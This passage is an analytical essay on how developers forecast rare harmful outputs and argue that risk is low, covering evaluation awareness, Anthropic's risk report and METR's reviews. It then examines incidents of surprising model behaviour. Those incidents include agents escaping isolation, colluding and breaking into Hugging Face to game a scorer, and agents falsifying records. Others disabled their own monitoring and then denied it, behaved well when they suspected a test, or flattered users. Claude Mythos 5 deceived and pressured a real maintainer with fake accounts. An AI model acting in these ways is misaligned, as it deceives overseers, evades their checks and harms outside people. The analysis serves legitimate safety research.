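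The researchers then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest requests. In a made-up example, the riskiest request in 100 succeeds with probability 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the developer can calculate the probability for larger numbers of requests without sending any more.

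| Riskiest request in | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |

To make real forecasts, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten riskiest test requests:

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, and a and b are constants from the fit. The straight line has some support from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

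To test the method, the team had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of several Claude models, they calculated the probability that the model would respond to each request with one particular harmful sentence. They then drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and used each to forecast the highest probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

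Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests.

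Testing for a single fixed sentence is artificial because a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested dangerous advice. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast whether some unusual system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The new method had only a modest advantage in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, when no prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose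 the bad answer. Its average error in those cases was 14 points, compared with 18.

A service can also produce a harmful answer when no single request is especially risky. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets one is 63%.

These forecasts come much closer than a clean test to describing what will happen after release, but they have not yet been shown to work at nearly the scale needed. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas predicting a billion answers from 1,000 tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, but a real attacker studies the model's refusals and changes the next request accordingly.

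### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three and the forecasts both assume that a model treats a test question the same way as an identical question from a customer. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose a model suspects 90% of tests and never fails when it suspects one. Then only 1,000 of its 10,000 clean results are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 3 million failures a day at a billion answers a day. If the model recognises every test, the results put no bound on its failure rate with customers.

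Developers do not know what share of tests their models recognise. The easiest way to estimate it is to count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. The drop in how often Claude Opus 5 wrote this is unexplained. It would be good news if the model had become less suspicious, but the model may only have stopped mentioning its suspicions.

The second possibility is realistic. On several evaluations, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model suspected it was being tested but never wrote this down. If a model suspected a random 5% of its tests, discarding those tests would only raise the bound from 3 to about 3.2 in 10,000. But a model is probably most suspicious of the most contrived and tempting situations, which are often the ones developers built to reveal a dangerous aim.

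Suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion is a more direct check. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, this raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%, so the original 0% was no basis for a promise. If that 0% had come from 1,000 runs, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of only 0.3%. The 8% doesn't predict the rate customers would see either, because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour and altering activations can disturb a model in other ways.

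Passing a test is more reassuring if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and a harmless model would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. But suppose a dangerous model would recognise the tests 80% of the time and pass by behaving well, and would still pass 10% of the time when it didn't recognise them. It would then pass 82% of the time overall, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 4.3%.

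Anthropic and its critics disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment tests. In August, Anthropic maintained that the effect on its tests was only partial. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The calculation above supports him on that point, though it does not show how likely such a model is.

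Developers can make their tests more realistic, which seemed to help in Anthropic's experiments. They can also build tests from past conversations with customers, as Jones and colleagues suggest. That is harder for a new kind of agent, which has no past conversations.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

For the most serious harms, a developer cannot wait to count failures, so it has to argue from other evidence. The most detailed public example of such an argument is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. Its three main subjects are automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and the risk that a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe.

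Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. The company accepts that this full understanding might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist. Nobody can yet look for such computations directly, so Anthropic has to use indirect evidence to show that they are absent.

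It divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm safeguards would prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
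| Unknown and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The safeguards include automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, closed environments for testing, and reviews of code before anyone uses it. Anthropic defends "very unlikely" in the second row with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons, but these may share a weakness, because much of what the company knows about its earlier models also comes from testing them.

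The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising what they are doing. Anthropic's evidence is that the models did poorly on its tests of these abilities. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on this one. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is much less useful if the model can plan without writing it down.

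A hypothetical example shows how much that dependence matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the models lack covert abilities and 5% if they have them, and there is a 95% chance that they lack them. The total risk is about 0.26%, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the first claim is wrong. More evidence for the later claims would barely change the total.

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now but objects to several others. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, including planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and escaping from the company's computers. Mowshowitz argues that because the company chose these eight and prepared for them, ruling them out is poor evidence about the ones it did not think of. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a serious problem,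 because the company did not notice that its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation until an incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a risk rating of "very low", then chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Both accounts can be right if the incidents were one reason for the uncertainty. Mowshowitz notes that the overall rating could hardly have been lower than "low" anyway, because Anthropic gave that same rating to one component, the risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose.

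### METR's reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR has reviewed this kind of argument since that report, and agreed with its conclusion in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk higher than before, though still very low. It had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, try to hide what they had done. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

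In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the August claims about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

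The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor. The reviewers had no opportunity to test the models or the monitoring for this review, so their criticism is stronger as an assessment of the report's argument than as a finding about how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

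In Anthropic's defence, a rating of "low" does not mean the company has ruled out misalignment. It acknowledges in its report that covert abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale. Its critics raise some of the same points. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the review, which included a concern that the company might be shaping its models to do well on the things it measures. Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed, but objects that it concedes a weakness without changing its conclusion.

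METR's reason for agreeing matters because limited abilities protect only temporarily, given how fast time horizons have been growing. A developer might hope to carry some of the assurance over to its next model if alignment training or safeguards were the main reason to expect low risk. But if the main reason is that the current model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to make the case again for each new model, with less margin.

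Anthropic gave METR much more information for its review of the claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of automation in AI research that the company had set in advance. Anthropic had revised the wording of that threshold since its previous report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, but the promise attached to it is weaker if the developer can change the threshold when a model is close to crossing it.

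### Promises that nobody can score

It would be hard to show that any of these ratings was wrong. Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year and "low" meant 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99.9% under the first rating and 99% under the second, so we would learn almost nothing from such a year about which rating was right.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

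She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the investigators, who might otherwise be too friendly to the companies that let them in. METR had already tried assessing several developers at once in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which examined the risks from agents that the companies use internally.

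Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, since developers have trade secrets to protect. But when a company removes important evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's assessment of its research, everyone else has to decide how far to trust the assessor.

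## Judging developers by the behaviour that surprised them

We can judge developers by how they handled surprises that have already happened, which is easier than assessing a promise about a catastrophe that may never happen. For each surprise, we can ask whether anyone foresaw the behaviour, who noticed it, whether the developer found a cause, what evidence it had, and whether its fix held. The answers help show how well the developer can predict a model's behaviour, explain it, and change it on purpose.

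### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts of a developer being surprised by its models' behaviour. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and no test or training measurement had flagged this. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the investigation. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

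A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4. Many of the creatures appeared in answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which means that Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

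The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, because it seemed to grow with each new model. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

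A reward unrelated to creatures would score answers with creatures higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it checked, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). With 21 independent datasets, such a reward would score answers with creatures higher in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Comparing enough rewards will turn up one that looks suspicious by chance, but OpenAI already had a reason to suspect this one. The result also fits the Price equation, since answers with creatures tended to score higher.

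OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. For example, if the rate doubled from 40 to 80 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy responses, it might also double from 0.5 to 1 per 10,000 other responses. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself, because developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company found that its models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

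OpenAI explains well what training did, based on outputs, reward scores and training data, but it doesn't describe any study of the model's activations. Training a copy without the suspected reward would be a stronger test, similar to how Wang and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect advice, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

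In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often, but retiring a personality that produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions would have had that effect even if the model had stayed the same. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, which supports the idea that the habit had spread.

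Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. This hides the habit without removing it from the parameters. We would need figures for a model trained entirely after March to know whether the real fix worked, and OpenAI's article gives none.

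### The flattery that passed OpenAI's tests

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update got through its checks.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial, and released the new version.

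The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added a reward based on the same clicks. A model that learns in training to earn approval by agreeing with people will also do well in a trial that measures approval.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the statement in a blog post and called it "relatively thin".

 

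OpenAI's later account was fuller but still provisional. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.14 points higher overall (0.24 − 0.10). If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher (0.20 − 0.18), and training begins to push the model toward flattery.

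OpenAI described no experiment that separated the effects of the three changes. Testing every combination would take eight versions of the model. But the company could repair the damage without knowing which changes had caused it. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and brought back the old behaviour.

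OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' impressions block a release. But a sycophancy test can't detect mentions of goblins, and a year later the company was again relying on people to notice that something seemed odd.

### Grok's written instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a public apology a few days later, xAI blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Among other things, the instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The company said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment.

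Instructions are much easier to investigate than rewards, because a developer can delete a line and compare the answers without retraining the model. But xAI did not publish its results, so outsiders had to take its word for which lines mattered. The lines it quoted did not mention Hitler. They may explain why the behaviour started that week, but a full explanation would have to include why this model responded to them with praise of Hitler rather than ordinary rudeness.

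Removing the instructions ended the episode. About a week later, xAI reported a related fault in its new model, Grok 4. When people asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and could pick up a name from viral posts about the earlier messages.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The agent incidents of 2026 were more serious and harder to explain. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR carried out with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

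Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found and erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The fix closed one route but did not change whatever led the agents to look for others.

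Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that it seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers. OpenAI was not using that check.

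The investigators took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents label the reasons each one gave. The labels included information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, solutions or related data for 89, and helping other agents for 21. Agents averaged almost four labels each, so these counts can't show which motive mattered most. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

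Their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files. They do not report examining the models' activations. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Their account of the agents' motives therefore depends on what the agents wrote.

There are reasons to take that writing seriously. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but they did not seem to disguise their reasoning. The work was also long and complicated, and models usually need written reasoning for such work. But at least 96 transcripts contained faked results, although all those the investigators found were small tests. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that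 model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Even if the account of the motives is right, it doesn't explain why training produced agents that would go so far to satisfy a scorer. That question was outside the investigation's agreed scope, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. One researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from one another, but the investigators did not test this.

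OpenAI could check part of the explanation by running the same agents on tasks that are all solvable, or by telling them accurately how it scores their answers. If the cheating then stopped, the test itself would be an important part of the cause. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum version of the report, complained about the lack of such experiments and about OpenAI's power to redact. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

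OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans to tighten the security of its research systems, monitor more chains of thought and change how it trains and audits models. Better security could prevent another break-in even if nobody explains the first. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the report contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning, which would have let outsiders judge OpenAI's explanation.

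In October, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. "Too persistent" describes the behaviour more than it explains it. OpenAI could make it an explanation by predicting that agents will weaken monitoring only when it gets in the way of their task, then testing cases where it doesn't. The answer matters because monitoring is part of the plan OpenAI adopted after the break-in.

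### Replaying what Claude Mythos 5 did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went further by replaying an incident under different conditions. In late July 2026, it had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. Out-Law reports that the institute had never before seen such severe, unprompted deception of a real person.

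AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found 19 cases of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage Willison quotes. Nine of those cases came from Mythos 5, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

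The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

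If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, they should have become rarer as the evidence accumulated. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The last result suggests that the model wasn't ignoring its summary, since an explicit order in the summary usually stopped it. The mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the model's answer to a direct question may not show what it represents internally during an attack. The researchers relied on its answers and its chain of thought, and acknowledge that they can't easily verify either.

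The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

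Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness of the mistakes is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because cybersecurity challenges are often simulated, and a model that expected a simulation from the start would also tend to make mistakes in that direction. A better sign is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task, despite finding no good evidence for it.

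To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined why models stopped short in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
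| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

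Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this question, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could investigate it by suppressing the newer models' internal signs of suspicion and repeating the scenarios, as Anthropic did in its experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

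Anthropic's research supports part of AISI's account. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, the company found a similar bias towards treating targets as simulated. It also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The deeper cause remains uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training put too much weight on completing tasks, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack details of the training. Anthropic has those details, so it could better test the idea.

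### Which surprises become public

Published cases are a biased sample of what surprises developers. A company has more reason to write about a harmless mystery it has solved than about one it hasn't. Suppose a developer encounters 20 surprises and explains five. If it publishes four of the five solved cases and two of the 15 unsolved ones, readers will see a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 25%. Incidents that affect other organisations are harder to keep private, which may be one reason the serious cases here have weaker explanations than the goblin case.

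Even developers never notice some of their models' surprising behaviour. Anyone can count how often a model mentions goblins, but no single word would reveal that it had begun to give slightly worse advice to some group of people. Anthropic's search for agent incidents shows how easily a company can miss more serious behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

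Uneventful use creates the opposite bias, because nobody writes a report when a model behaves as its developer expected. But it is hard to say how much of that use should count. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. In many of the larger collection's transcripts, the model probably could not have reached an outside system, so the second figure is weak evidence of what a model does when it has the chance.

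METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training produced the motives behind them. Until companies publish a complete log, these cases can show how developers investigate surprising behaviour, but not how often they manage to explain it.

| Case | Foreseen? | Who noticed? | Cause found? | Main evidence | Did the fix hold? |
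|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | No | Users and staff | Mostly: a reward, probably reinforced by reused outputs | Outputs, reward scores and training data | Too late for GPT-5.5; no figures for later models |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Staff had discussed the risk but had no release test for it | Some testers sensed a problem; it became clear after release | Provisionally: a combination of changes | OpenAI's review of the update | Yes, by restoring the old version |
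| Grok's posts | No sign that xAI expected them | Users of X and xAI | Instructions, according to xAI | Experiments that xAI did not publish | Yes, but a related fault followed |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI missed warning signs | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI learned of it later | A likely motive, but no cause in training | Chains of thought and messages | An earlier repair failed within about a day; the later plan is unproven |
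| OpenAI's October cases | Unclear | OpenAI disclosed them | No | Nothing that satisfied OpenAI | Unknown |
| Mythos 5's attack | No | AISI's security team | Partly: a mistaken belief is not enough to explain it | Replays, answers and chains of thought | Newer models attack less but suspect tests more |
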